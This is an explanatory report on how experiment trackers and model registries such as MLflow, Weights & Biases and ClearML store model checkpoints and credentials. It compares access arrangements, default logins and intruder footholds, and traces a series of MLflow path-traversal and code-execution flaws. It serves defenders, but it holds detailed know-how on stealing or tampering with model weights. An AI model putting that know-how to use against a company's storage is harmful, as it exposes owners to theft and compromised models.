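# Experiment trackers and model registries as routes to model checkpoints

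## What experiment trackers and model registries do and what they store

An experiment tracker is a service that records the settings, metrics and output files of a machine-learning model's training runs. A model registry is a catalogue of named, versioned models that records where each version's files are stored. The best-known products combine the two. Teams adopt them because a group may train the same model dozens of times with different settings and, without a shared record, lose track of which settings, code and data produced the version that worked.

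The same record is useful to an intruder. Trackers and registries hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or point to where they are stored, and many hold passwords and keys too. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Whether access to the tool gives access to the weights depends partly on the intruder's foothold, meaning the first access the intruder gains (a request the server wrongly answers, a stolen key, code running on a machine). It depends much more on the foothold's reach, the set of files and systems the intruder can read or change from there. That might be a few accuracy charts or every model the company has trained.

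### The life of a training run

A researcher training an image classifier can log the work to MLflow, an open-source tracker and registry, by adding a few lines to the training script. The script then opens a run when it starts. In MLflow, a run is one execution of a piece of code, and an experiment is a group of runs and models for the same task. The script first sends the parameters, which are settings the researcher chose in advance, such as the learning rate. After one pass over the training data, it might send the first metric, such as the error on a held-back set of images.

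The backend store is normally a database. MLflow's *Backend Stores* lists its contents as identifiers for runs and models, tags, start and end times, parameters and metrics. A fresh installation creates an SQLite database, which is a single file on the local disk, whereas earlier versions wrote a directory of plain files. A team can configure the server to use a larger database such as PostgreSQL instead. At this stage the system contains no weights, so someone who copied the entire database would learn how the training was going but could not run the model.

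A training script can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one point in training. Some also include the optimizer state (the training algorithm's own running values), which a team needs to resume the run. The example in MLflow's documentation makes 100 passes over the data and logs a checkpoint at every tenth, so one run leaves ten copies of the model. For each checkpoint, MLflow writes a short record with a unique model ID to the database and the file itself to the artifact store, which is a disk or cloud bucket. An artifact is any file that a run logs, such as a dataset, plot or checkpoint. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* explains that these files are too large for the database and that people open them less often, so cheap object storage such as Amazon S3 suits them better.

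When automatic logging is on, MLflow records parameters, metrics and models from common libraries such as PyTorch. A team can therefore accumulate model files in its tracker without anyone deciding to save each one.

Next the script tests each checkpoint and logs the result. Since version 3, MLflow can link that result to the checkpoint and to the dataset used in the test. One search can then return all the checkpoints of a run, sorted from most to least accurate, or every model across several experiments that passes some threshold. The researcher can load the best one by its ID alone, whereas before they needed the run's ID and the file's path. This makes checkpoints easier to find and load for anyone who can query the server, including unauthorized users.

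In the last step, the researcher registers the best checkpoint under a name. MLflow numbers the models registered under each name in order, starting with version 1. The team can tag a version, for instance to show that it has passed its pre-deployment checks, and can give it an alias, a movable label such as "champion". If production systems refer to the alias instead of a version number, moving it to another version changes which model customers use. MLflow's registry requires a database, so an installation that still uses the old directory of plain files has a tracker but no registry.

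Each registered version also links to the run that produced it. Such links are lineage data, which record the code, data and run that produced each model. Trackio, a smaller tracker, also links an artifact to the runs that later used it, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Artifacts*. Someone can follow these links from a production model back to its training data and forward to whatever the team built on the model.

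A model can be registered without moving any files. Hugging Face's *Registry* describes a registry as a shared catalogue whose entries are pointers. The registry of Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial tracker, works the same way. When a user links a model to a collection, W&B adds a pointer without copying the model. An intruder who obtains only the catalogue therefore learns where the models are stored but still needs a way to read them.

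Checkpoints that a team thinks it has deleted may still be in the artifact store. When someone deletes a run, MLflow keeps its metadata and artifacts so that the team can restore it, and the files are removed only when an administrator runs a separate clean-up command. If nobody runs that command, the files may stay on the server for years. According to W&B's *Artifact data privacy and compliance*, users can restore a deleted artifact for seven days by default.

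### MLflow, Weights & Biases and ClearML

Most of the published security work is on three platforms. They store broadly similar things but differ in who runs them and what else they collect.

Anyone can install MLflow. A person working alone doesn't need a server, but a team needs one to handle requests to both the database and the artifact store. Companies also sell MLflow as a managed service. Databricks' *Track model development using MLflow* describes a hosted tracking server that requires no set-up, AWS's *MLflow Tracking Servers* describes a similar service in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, and Microsoft has made Azure Machine Learning workspaces compatible with MLflow. The name "MLflow" can therefore refer to a process that a student started on a shared machine or to a managed enterprise product. This difference matters for security because MLflow lists role-based access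 control, which limits each user to certain models, as a benefit of its registry only when Databricks or another managed service hosts it.

Weights & Biases (W&B) runs a shared cloud service and dedicated clouds with isolated infrastructure for single customers, and sells a version that customers run themselves. Its central database stores metadata on users, teams, projects, experiments and artifacts, along with reports, system metrics and console logs. Artifact files, media and other run files go in a storage bucket, which W&B manages by default, though customers can supply their own. Customers can also log a "reference artifact", in which case W&B keeps a link and some metadata but never receives the file.

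Console logs contain whatever the training script prints, and W&B collects them automatically. If a script prints a password, the password ends up in those logs. On W&B's hosted services, the logs stay in the central database even if the customer uses its own storage bucket. If the user turns on code saving, W&B also records the latest commit in Git (a version-control system), any uncommitted changes, and a list of the software the run depends on.

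Teams can install the ClearML server themselves or use a version that its vendor hosts. The server has three parts: a web server for the interface, an API server that records tasks and answers queries about them, and a file server that stores media and models. ClearML logs each task's input and output models and its interim checkpoints, and gives each model its own ID. It uploads a model's weights file to the file server or a cloud bucket only if the user has named a storage destination. Otherwise, it registers only the file's path on the training machine.

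ClearML runs jobs as well as recording them. Its server comes with an agent, a program that fetches tasks and executes them. Under ClearML's installation instructions, the administrator supplies access keys for the agent, plus a Git username and password so that it can open private code repositories. A server set up this way holds credentials that can read the company's source code, even before anyone has trained a model on it.

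MLflow's usage figures are high, but they overstate its lead over W&B. Arghire, in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported more than 60 million downloads a month and over 27,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users star projects they like. Downloads include every automated reinstallation, so the number of working servers must be far smaller. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, counted the GitHub projects that depend on each of eight tools and found 35,297 for MLflow and 5,692 for W&B. After they removed tutorials, projects with fewer than ten stars and projects in languages other than Python, 644 remained for MLflow and 688 for W&B. They then searched the code and found that 400 and 447 of these actually used the tool. MLflow's sixfold lead thus consists mostly of exercises and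 small personal projects. The study did not include ClearML, and no count of public code can cover companies' private projects, which contain most of the models worth stealing. Other trackers include Neptune, which OpenAI has bought.

### What an intruder could want

*Becoming the trainer* examines the parts of a training environment from an attacker's point of view. Hawkins, who wrote it, works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that stages attacks on companies at their request. Together, his account and the platforms' documentation suggest four things worth taking from a tracker or registry.

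Hawkins describes artifact storage as the place that holds the fully trained model and its weights. If the tracker serves files from that storage, an intruder with access to the tracker may need nothing else to get the weights.

Trackers and registries also store pointers to model files (bucket names, paths and model IDs). An intruder who has a cloud key, or gets one later, can use these pointers to find the files without searching the company's entire storage. A pointer is no use to someone who doesn't have permission to read the location.

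Credentials can let someone move from a tracker to other systems, or from a researcher's laptop into the tracker. The address that an administrator gives MLflow for its database can include a username and password. Logging in to W&B from the command line saves the user's API key, which works as a password for programs, to a file in the home directory, according to the handbook of Harvard's Kempner Institute. Hawkins found MLflow credentials in plain text inside a notebook, an interactive document in which researchers write and run code. He adds that the machines that run training jobs frequently keep such credentials in environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program.

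The fourth is lineage data, which is easy to underrate because it contains no secrets in the ordinary sense. Training produces many checkpoints, most of them early, failed or superseded. The registry shows which few matter, and Hawkins notes that this helps an attacker choose a model to steal or tamper with. The larger the model, the more copying this saves. If each of the ten checkpoints in the earlier example took up one terabyte, an intruder with the rankings could copy just the best one, instead of copying all ten terabytes to be sure of getting it. That would take a tenth of the time and create less traffic for defenders to notice.

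### Model files that can run code

The format of a model file determines whether an intruder who can change the file can also attack the people who load it. Pickle, a Python format long common for models, can store almost any Python object. A pickle file is in effect a small program that rebuilds the object, with instructions to look up functions by name and call them. Python follows these instructions as it loads the file. In a normal file, the functions only assemble the model, but the format does not limit which functions can be named, so a malicious file can start any program that the user loading it has permission to run. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, designed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file contains a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no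 instruction for calling a function, so a correct loader has nothing to execute.

Trackers are currently used with both pickle and safetensors files. MLflow's example of a typical artifact is a pickled model, while Hugging Face's example logs a safetensors checkpoint. An intruder who can read the files can steal the weights in either format. The format matters when the intruder can write to the artifact store, because a doctored pickle file gives them control of whichever machine loads the model next.

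### How the security field labels flaws

A CVE is a public identifier for one software flaw, made up of the year and a serial number. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs a login and how much damage a successful attack does. According to Arghire, CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow, has a score of 9.3, which is in the "critical" band. The score doesn't measure the risk to a particular company's installation. An attacker may be able to take every checkpoint from one company and none from another that runs the same vulnerable version of MLflow, depending on where each company keeps its artifacts and what its server has permission to read.

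## Where the model files lie and who can read them

An intruder in a tracker can copy a company's models only if the tracker, or something the intruder finds in it, gives access to the storage that holds the model files. Teams handle tracking and storage in four main ways. The tracker may record only metrics, while the checkpoints are stored elsewhere. It may record the location of each file, which users open with their own cloud credentials. The tracker's server may fetch files for users, which MLflow calls proxied access. Or the vendor may store the files and give users links that expire.

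By default, MLflow uses proxied access, W&B uses vendor storage with expiring links, and ClearML comes closest to recording only metrics. Each platform also supports other arrangements, and a single server can use several at once.

### Metrics only

In the simplest arrangement, the training script sends its settings and metrics to the tracker and writes its checkpoints to a separate disk or bucket. All three platforms allow this, since a run doesn't have to log any files. Reading the weights then requires an account on the training machines or permission to read the bucket. People use the ordinary credentials for that storage, such as a cloud key on a laptop, which the tracker never receives.

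ClearML's default comes close to this, since the checkpoint stays on the training machine. But other software can change that default without the researcher choosing to. For example, Ultralytics makes a library for training image-recognition models, and its ClearML integration uploads each new task's model files to ClearML's file server.

### Pointers and personal credentials

When the tool stores only a pointer to the model files, it returns an address to a user who loads a model. The user's computer then opens the bucket with the user's own cloud credentials, and the cloud provider decides whether to allow access.

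W&B supports this through the reference artifacts described earlier. For each file, W&B records the size, a checksum (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and, if the bucket keeps old versions, the version number. W&B's software on the user's machine looks for cloud credentials in the same places as the cloud provider's own tools. For sensitive files, W&B recommends either reference artifacts or private hosting.

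ClearML users get a similar result by naming a cloud bucket as the destination for their models. According to ClearML's *Storage*, every machine that uses a file then needs its own access to the bucket. ClearML can read the credentials from a configuration file on each machine, from environment variables or from a cloud role. The configuration file can hold a separate key for each bucket, but a key in its general section applies to every bucket without one of its own. The quickest set-up is therefore one key with broad access on every laptop and training machine, and an intruder on any of them could read all the models.

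MLflow administrators can turn off proxying and make a bucket the default location for new experiments. Users' machines then get only the address from the server, and transfer the files to and from the bucket directly. This means the server doesn't have to handle large files, but MLflow's developers warn that it may not be good practice for controlling access.

If users can download model weights from Amazon S3 through MLflow's web interface, the MLflow server can read those weights, even when the administrator has turned proxying off. Since version 3.15.0, when a user clicks to download a file, the server creates a pre-signed URL, a web address with a signature that lets anyone who holds it fetch that file for a limited time (300 seconds by default). The signature works only if the server's own credentials can read the file. Earlier versions passed the download through the server, which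 needed the same permission. To keep the server from reading the weights, the administrator has to withhold the bucket credentials from it, which makes these downloads fail.

Turning on proxying in MLflow doesn't change existing experiments. MLflow records an experiment's storage location when someone creates the experiment, so those that started with direct bucket access keep it. A team that turned on proxying to get cloud keys off its researchers' laptops may find that those researchers still need the keys for older work.

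### Proxied access

With proxied access, researchers don't need cloud keys. A training script sends its checkpoint to the MLflow server, which translates the address in the request into a bucket location and writes the file there. When a colleague loads the checkpoint, the server fetches it from the bucket and sends it to them. The server reads and writes these files using its service identity, which is the account or cloud role it runs under. If the administrator hasn't named a bucket, the server writes artifacts to a folder on its own disk and reads them with its operating-system account.

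This puts the bucket credentials in one place, where a company can guard them and audit their use more easily than on fifty laptops. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* lists three ways to supply credentials for S3: environment variables, a credentials file in the home directory, or an IAM role, which is a set of permissions that Amazon attaches to a machine. The choice matters if an intruder can read files on the server but can't run anything there. The intruder can read a key in a credentials file, and that key usually works until someone revokes it. A machine with a role instead gets temporary credentials over the network from the metadata service, an internal cloud address, and doesn't need to write them to disk.

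This setup is convenient, but everyone shares the server's access. According to MLflow's documentation, users get "an assumed role of access to all artifacts" that the server can read. The bucket receives every request from the same identity, so the cloud provider can't tell users apart, and only MLflow's own permission checks can give them different levels of access. The service identity may also have more permissions than MLflow needs. If its role covers every bucket in the company's account, an intruder who takes over the identity can read data that no one logged to MLflow.

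For files of 500 MB or more, recent versions of MLflow can split an upload into 100 MB parts and sign a link for each, so that the user's machine sends the parts straight to the bucket. Administrators who use S3-compatible storage can require signed links for all uploads and downloads of run and model files, in which case the server rejects requests to carry the data itself. The server still controls who gets a link and signs each one under its service identity, so an intruder has the same reach as if the server had carried the file.

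ClearML's file server does a similar job from its own disk, using the operating-system account it runs under. According to ClearML, the file server has required a token (a string that proves the user has logged in) since version 1.16.0. Earlier versions had no such check, even if the administrator had set up a login for the web interface, so anyone who could reach the file server's separate port on the same machine could open a team's checkpoints. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-24592* (2024), an entry in a flaw database maintained by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, classifies the missing check as a vulnerability that let outsiders read, change and delete files.

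### Vendor storage and expiring links

By default, W&B uploads artifacts to a private Google Cloud bucket in the United States. It encrypts them in storage and in transit, which protects against a stolen disk or a tapped connection but not against someone with a valid login, because the storage service decrypts the file for any request W&B has authorised.

To load a model, the user's software logs in with an API key and requests the file from W&B. W&B checks that the user can see the project, signs a link under its own service identity and returns it. The software downloads the file directly from the bucket. According to Weights & Biases, links for reading last one hour and links for writing last 24 hours, since large uploads take longer. The expiry limits the damage if a link leaks, but it does little against a stolen API key, because the thief can use the key to request another link.

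Customers can use their own bucket instead, but W&B still needs permission to sign links for it, so its service identity can read the weights there too. The customer owns the storage, has its own access logs and can revoke that permission. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, W&B can use either a stored account key or a managed identity, which needs no stored key. For a dedicated cloud, W&B instructs customers to give the managed identity read and write access to the whole storage account, so the identity can also open anything else stored there.

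Teams within a company may have less separation than they expect. W&B gives the example of a company where the Kappa team uses the shared bucket and the newer Omega team has its own. Omega can read Kappa's files, although Kappa can't read Omega's. To isolate both teams, the company has to give Kappa its own bucket too.

MLflow's signed links work in much the same way, except that the company usually runs the signing server itself. A company that hosts W&B on its own machines also runs W&B's signing server and has to protect the credentials used to sign the links.

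### Default logins on self-hosted servers

In both server-run arrangements, the tool's own login protects the weights from outsiders. A new MLflow server has no login. It accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which is safe enough for one person on a laptop but useless for a team. To share the server, an administrator has to make it listen on the network, which doesn't turn on a login. Servers in containers (isolated packages of software) typically need the same setting. Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has checked the host name in each request and restricted which websites can send requests through a user's browser. These checks stop some browser-based attacks, but they don't establish who is making the request.

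Administrators can turn on a login when they start the MLflow server. This creates an administrator account with a default password that is printed in the documentation, and MLflow recommends changing it as soon as possible (*Authentication with Username and Password*). Red Hat's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the default credentials themselves as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-2635. MLflow doesn't limit the number of login attempts. Users can avoid entering their password each time by saving it unencrypted in a file in their home directory.

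Once login is turned on, every user can read every experiment and registered model by default. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes this default as a floor, so giving someone access to a single experiment doesn't block them from the others. To block them, an administrator has to lower the default for everyone or, since version 3.17, add an explicit denial. Before that version, anyone who could open an experiment could also open everything inside it, including its models. Administrators can also divide a server into isolated workspaces, but that feature is off by default.

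ClearML's self-hosted server is also open by default. ClearML says the server does not restrict access until an administrator adds a web login by listing users and passwords in a configuration file. The passwords are stored there in plain text unless the administrator chooses the option for hashed passwords (scrambled versions that are hard to reverse). The server's components also come with default secrets that are public. Turning on the web login automatically revokes the web server's default keys, but the administrator has to replace the others, including those of the API server and the file server, or keep outsiders off the network.

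### Three intruders and a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company has trained a model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in about 19 minutes. Three intruders have different footholds in the company's tracker:

- Intruder A has a read-only user key, a credential for the tracker that lets its holder view and download files but not change them.
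- Intruder B can read any file on the server that the tracking software can read, but can't run programs there or send requests from it.
- Intruder C has the server's service identity and can do whatever that account or role has permission to do.

The table assumes that the checkpoint is in a cloud bucket, that the permission checks work as documented, that no one has left a cloud key in a log or notebook, and that all three intruders can connect to the tracker and the bucket over the network. In the first two arrangements, the server has no permission to read the bucket. For proxied access, the server is an MLflow server that requires a login and uses the default permissions. For vendor links, the stolen key belongs to someone with access to the model's project, and "the server" means the one that signs the links.

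| Arrangement | A: read-only user key | B: can read files on the server | C: has the service identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics only | No weights. Sees settings and results. | No weights. Can copy the tracker's records. | No weights. The identity can't read the bucket. |
| Pointers and personal credentials | No weights. Learns the file's address. | No weights. Learns the addresses of all files. | No weights. The identity can't read the bucket. |
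| Proxied access | Gets the weights through an ordinary download. | Gets the weights if a bucket key or working password is in a readable file. | Gets the weights, and anything else the identity can read. |
| Vendor storage and expiring links | Gets the weights through a signed link. | Gets the weights if a signing credential is in a readable file. | Gets the weights, and those in any other bucket the identity can read. |

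Under proxied access or vendor links, a read-only key is enough to take the entire model, because the server is designed to give models to anyone with read access. An attacker who can read the server's own files may still not get the weights if the server gets its cloud credentials from a role, even though this seems to be a deeper break-in.

What B can reach depends on small choices by the administrator. If the bucket key is in a credentials file, B can copy it and go straight to the storage. Keys in environment variables may be no safer, since Linux also presents a running program's environment as a file. B might instead find a working login in MLflow's configuration file, which contains the password the server used to create its administrator account. Even a strong password set there would work for B if the administrator never changed it. If the company had kept the default folder on the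 server's disk instead of using a bucket, B could copy the checkpoint directly.

C can bypass the tracker. The bucket accepts requests from the service identity even when they don't come through the tracking server, so the tracker's permissions don't apply and its logs may not record the downloads. The bucket's own logs, if the company keeps them, would list the downloads under the server's name. At a vendor with many customers, the same access could expose more than one company's models.

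The pointer row is the least secure of the "no weights" results. If the company uses MLflow and lets the server sign download links for its web interface, A can download the model through that interface and C can read it from the bucket. B can also read it from the bucket if the server's cloud key is in a readable file. This setup then protects the weights little better than proxied access does, although the researchers still have cloud keys on their laptops.

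The table is not a reliable ranking, because all three intruders start in the tracker, which makes arrangements that keep weights and credentials out of it look safer. An intruder who starts on a researcher's laptop might find a bucket key in ClearML's configuration file, and one who starts on a training machine might find the checkpoint itself. Proxied access removes many of those keys but relies on a server that can open everything. Which is safer depends on whether the company is better at protecting one server or many personal machines.

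### How teams configure the tools

The documentation describes what each tool does by default, but not how many organisations keep the default settings. It doesn't show what share of MLflow servers require a login, how many administrators still use the published password, or whether a typical service identity can read one folder or a company's entire storage. The defaults are a poor guide to actual access, which may be more or less restricted. MLflow recommends that teams put production servers behind a VPN or a separate web server that checks logins, and a company that does so is little affected by MLflow's open default. Another company may have opened a private test server to the network for a colleague and never gone back to the settings.

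The documentation also describes how the permission checks should work, and the code may differ. NVD's *CVE-2025-15381 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes a gap in MLflow's checks on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI application did. With login turned on, any user could read traces from experiments that the administrator had closed to them. The same mistake in the code that serves artifacts would be far more serious under proxied access, because the bucket would return any file that the service identity can read.

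## Code audits of MLflow: file-read and path traversal flaws

Outside researchers audit MLflow's code for gaps like the one in its trace permissions, then test what they find on a server they set up themselves. The flaws most directly relevant to stored weights are path traversal flaws, in which a user-supplied file path leads outside its intended directory.

In a simple case, a server keeps charts in one folder and returns whichever chart a user names. If the server adds the user's text to the folder's path and opens the result without checking it, someone can use "..", which means "the folder above this one", to leave the chart folder and read a password file elsewhere on the disk. A safe server first works out where the full path leads and refuses to open anything outside the folder.

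### Why model registries are prone to path traversal

This problem is harder for a registry because its users supply the folder as well as the file name. When someone registers a model in MLflow, their software sends the server a "source", the address of the folder that holds the model's files. The server saves the source in its database with the new model version. When someone later requests one of the version's files, the server looks up the source, adds the file name and opens the file at that address with its own permissions. If the source is a folder of system settings, the server returns those settings as if they were model files.

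MLflow can't solve this by confining every model source to one directory, because a legitimate source may be a folder on the server's disk, a bucket at one of several cloud providers or a location in Databricks' file system. The server has to interpret each address and check whether it is safe. It also has to check experiments' artifact locations, which the person creating the experiment can choose.

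### CVE-2023-1177 and files in remote storage

CIRCL's *ghsa-xg73-94fp-g449* (2023) reproduces the advisory on CVE-2023-1177 that MLflow's maintainers published on 24 March 2023. The flaw affected every version before 2.2.1. The server didn't properly restrict which paths it read, so an outsider could download files unrelated to MLflow. The attacker needed no account and no help from a user, only the ability to send requests to a company's registry hosted on the server program that comes with open-source MLflow.

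According to the advisory, the flaw exposed files on the server's own disk and "any files stored in remote locations to which the host server has access". The remote access is the most important detail for model weights, because if the server's service identity could read a bucket of checkpoints, an outsider could use the flaw to make the server fetch them.

This gives an attacker more access than intruder B had in the previous section, who needed to find a bucket key or a working password in a file on the server. With CVE-2023-1177, keeping the key off the disk and giving the machine a cloud role instead wouldn't have helped, because the server used the role on the attacker's behalf. The attacker still couldn't do everything intruder C could, since the advisory describes downloading files, not changing them.

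CVE-2023-1177 may have given attackers little extra access to checkpoints that a team had logged to MLflow. If a server uses proxied access and has no login, anyone who can connect to it can download those checkpoints without exploiting the flaw. But the flaw exposed everything else the server could open, such as a bucket of models that the company had never connected to its registry.

The maintainers released the fix, version 2.2.1, on 2 March, 22 days before the advisory. They also strongly recommended that companies limit who can connect to the server, for example with a private network, a list of permitted addresses or a separate login check, and narrow the server's cloud credentials so that it can read only files related to MLflow. Narrower credentials would protect a company's other data from a flaw like this one, but not the checkpoints logged to MLflow, because the server has to be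 able to read those under proxied access.

Databricks' managed MLflow and MLflow on Azure Machine Learning were not affected. According to the advisory, neither service uses the two commands that start the open-source server, so neither ran the faulty code. Researchers on these platforms can use MLflow in their training scripts, but the vendor's own software handles the requests. The advisory lists the two services as examples and contains no assurance about other hosted versions, some of which may run the open-source server.

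The CVSS score of 9.8 for CVE-2023-1177 is a poor guide to how it compares with later flaws. The score is based on serious damage to data secrecy, data integrity and system availability, although the advisory describes only downloading. Most of the later file-read flaws are rated for damage to secrecy alone, which lowers their scores to 7.5. The newest version of CVSS has separate fields for harm to other systems, and the rating for CVE-2023-1177 has "none" in all of them, so it leaves out the storage bucket where the model weights would usually be.

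### Bounty programmes

CVE-2023-1177 and several of the later flaws in this section were reported through huntr, a bounty programme that pays outside researchers for finding flaws in open-source AI software. Huntr also assigned CVE-2023-1177 its number, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-1177*. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, also buys such reports and published two of the flaws that let an attacker run code on the server.

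Bounties paid for each accepted report give researchers a reason to look for variations of a flaw that the latest fix missed. This may partly explain why MLflow's flaws so often resemble one another. In GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, a list kept by a company that hosts software projects, one entry from 2024 describes a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-6909, and another describes a flaw similar to CVE-2023-6909. Because of the bounties, the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for flaws, as well as on the quality of the code.

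### The flaws from 2023 to 2026

The table shows the main path flaws in MLflow's server and its registry. "No" in the login column means that an attacker doesn't need an account on a server with MLflow's default settings. Such a flaw might not bypass a login that an administrator has turned on.

| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Login needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
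| CVE-2023-1177 | March 2023 | Before 2.2.1 | No | File reading, including remote storage |
| CVE-2023-1176 | March 2023 | Before 2.2.1 | Unclear | Learns whether a file exists |
| GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5 | May 2023 | Before 2.3.1 | No | File reading |
| CVE-2023-6975 | December 2023 | Before 2.9.2 | No | Code execution |
| CVE-2024-1483 | April 2024 | 2.9.2 | No | File reading |
| CVE-2025-11201 | October 2025 | Before a 2025 update | No | Code execution |
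| CVE-2026-2033 | 2026 | Before the 3.8.0 test release | No | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-2614 | May 2026 | 3.9.0 and earlier | No | File reading on the server's disk |
| CVE-2026-116690 | October 2026 | 3.10.0 to 3.16.1 | Not listed | File reading |

CVE-2023-1176, the mildest of these flaws, let an attacker check whether a file existed on the server or in remote storage, but not read it. An attacker could use this to confirm a guess about where a company keeps a checkpoint. It is unclear whether the attacker needs to log in. The advisory warns about anyone who can query the server, but the score of 3.3 in OSV's *GHSA-wp72-7hj9-5265* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, is based on an attacker who already has an account on the machine.

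On 1 May 2023, two months after the release of version 2.2.1, the maintainers published another advisory about reading files remotely, recorded in OSV's *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* (2023). They called the flaw "very similar" to CVE-2023-1177 and fixed it in version 2.3.1. A company that had upgraded to 2.2.1 in March was therefore still exposed and had to upgrade again.

Path flaws can also let an attacker run code. If a server writes a file to an unchecked path, an attacker can replace a file that the machine later executes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-422* (2026), an entry for CVE-2023-6975, describes command execution on the server and access to "data & models information". That phrase may mean the models themselves or only the records about them, but an attacker who can run commands as the server could probably reach both.

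The Zero Day Initiative's two flaws both allow remote code execution. *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) traces CVE-2025-11201 to a model path that the server used in "file operations" without checking it properly. Corgea, a security company, attributes CVE-2026-2033 to the same failure in the code that handles artifact paths, and its entry links to a test release of version 3.8.0. Neither description specifies whether the server read or wrote the file, though attackers more often get code to run by writing a file than by reading one.

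In both cases the attacker's code runs under the server's service account, which gives the attacker the full reach of intruder C from the earlier example. Yet both flaws score 8.1, below the 9.8 of CVE-2023-1177, which only let an attacker read files. They score lower because they are rated as harder to exploit. An administrator who fixed the highest score first would leave the flaws with the greatest reach until later.

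### Path flaws on machines that load models

MLflow has similar flaws in code that runs on the machines where people load models. A compressed archive stores a path for each file in it, and unpacking normally writes the file to that path. According to GitLab, some of MLflow's unpacking code before version 3.7.0 used these paths without checking them, so a doctored model archive could overwrite files outside the folder where MLflow was supposed to unpack it.

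To exploit this flaw, an attacker must control an archive that someone else will open, for instance by gaining write access to the artifact store. The attack then affects the researcher's or production team's machine, which may hold weights and cloud keys that the tracking server never had. GitLab considers the risk greatest on clusters shared by several teams and in systems that accept models from untrusted sources.

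On shared machines, an attacker may not need access to the tracker. Before version 3.11.0, MLflow created some temporary folders that every user of the machine could write to. If one of these folders was on a shared network drive, another user could replace a pickled model with a malicious one before MLflow loaded it.

Loading a pickle file can run code even when every path check works. GitLab's list for 2024 has nine entries on MLflow features that load untrusted files and can let them run code, covering model types from scikit-learn to PyTorch. Each entry lists the affected versions as a starting version "or newer" and gives no version in which the danger ends. A later release can't easily remove the danger while MLflow still loads those formats.

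### Why the fixes didn't last

Most of the early fixes added a check on the address but still let users supply an address for the server to read from later. This works only if the check and the code that opens the file interpret every address the same way. That is difficult with web-style addresses, which begin with a label for the type of storage, followed by a path and sometimes extra fields, and can represent ordinary characters as codes.

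MLflow 2.9.2 fixed CVE-2023-6909, a file-read flaw from December 2023 with a score of 7.5 in OSV's *GHSA-5r3q-93q3-f978* (2023). GitLab's list for 2024 contains eight more entries about paths that the server failed to check properly. Seven of these flaws gave attackers access to files, and one let them delete directories.

Some of these flaws arose because the check ignored parts of the address. In CVE-2024-1483, the attacker moved the harmful path from one optional field to another, and the server still followed it. Another flaw arose because a function meant to recognise addresses on the server's own disk mistook some of them for remote ones.

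In other cases, MLflow changed the address after checking it or used a different copy from the one it had checked. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1653* (2026) covers a 2024 flaw in which a new model version's source could pass the check, but the server then used the original text, which could lead somewhere else. Maintainers fixed it in version 2.12.1. In the deletion flaw, the server decoded the path once before the check and again afterwards, so a path that looked harmless when checked could be dangerous when used.

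The same mismatch appeared in code for particular kinds of storage. A flaw in version 2.15.1 affected only users who had set up Databricks' file system. MLflow checked the path in the URL but not the fields after it, before turning the whole URL into a path on the local disk. A researcher who tested only ordinary folders and Amazon buckets would have missed the flaw.

CVE-2026-2614 had a simpler cause. MLflow's registry also stores prompts, which are instructions for language models, and marks them with a tag. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), the server skipped the source check if a new model version had this tag. That would make some sense for a real prompt, which is text and has no folder of model files. But the person creating the entry supplied the tag, so an attacker could bypass the check by tagging a model version as a prompt.

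The flaw was exploitable because the code that later served files, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), read from the stored source without checking whether the entry was a prompt. The earlier code was written as if nobody would request a prompt's files, and the file-serving code as if the earlier code had already checked the source. Each assumption may have seemed reasonable to someone reading only that part of the code.

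The flaw affected all versions up to 3.9.0, and an attacker didn't need an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2614* rates it as "Important" and describes the result as a complete loss of confidentiality. But the descriptions mention only files on the server's own disk, not the remote locations in the CVE-2023-1177 advisory. The attacker can therefore reach only what intruder B can, and gets the weights if a readable file contains the checkpoint or a key to it.

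Version 3.10.0 added a check for entries with the prompt tag, according to *CVE-2026-2614* by the security company SentinelOne. The fix closes that exception but doesn't change the general design. SentinelOne also advises administrators to search the registry for versions whose source points to the server's own disk and to remove any that look suspicious. Such an entry could be evidence that someone used the flaw before the upgrade.

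*MLflow 3.10.0-3.16.1*, an entry in the catalogue of the security-testing company Pentest-Tools, lists the newest flaw, CVE-2026-116690, as an arbitrary file read published on 27 October 2026. It affects versions 3.10.0 to 3.16.1, so a company that moved from 3.9.0 to 3.10.0 to close CVE-2026-2614 replaced one file-read flaw with another. The entry gives no cause or login requirement, so the overlap with the earlier fix may be a coincidence. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* dates version 3.17.1 to 13 October, so companies that installed it immediately were outside the affected range two weeks before the flaw was published, and before most attackers could have heard of it.

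A more lasting fix would probably require the server to rely less on addresses from users. For example, the server could choose each model's folder and accept only an ID from the user. That would be a substantial change for teams that register models already stored elsewhere, which is one of the registry's main uses. As long as MLflow supports this use, developers could miss a check whenever they add a new type of storage or registry entry.

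### Flaws in the login and permission checks

Turning on MLflow's login should keep outsiders from exploiting most of the path flaws. That protection depends on the code that checks logins and permissions, and researchers have found mistakes there too.

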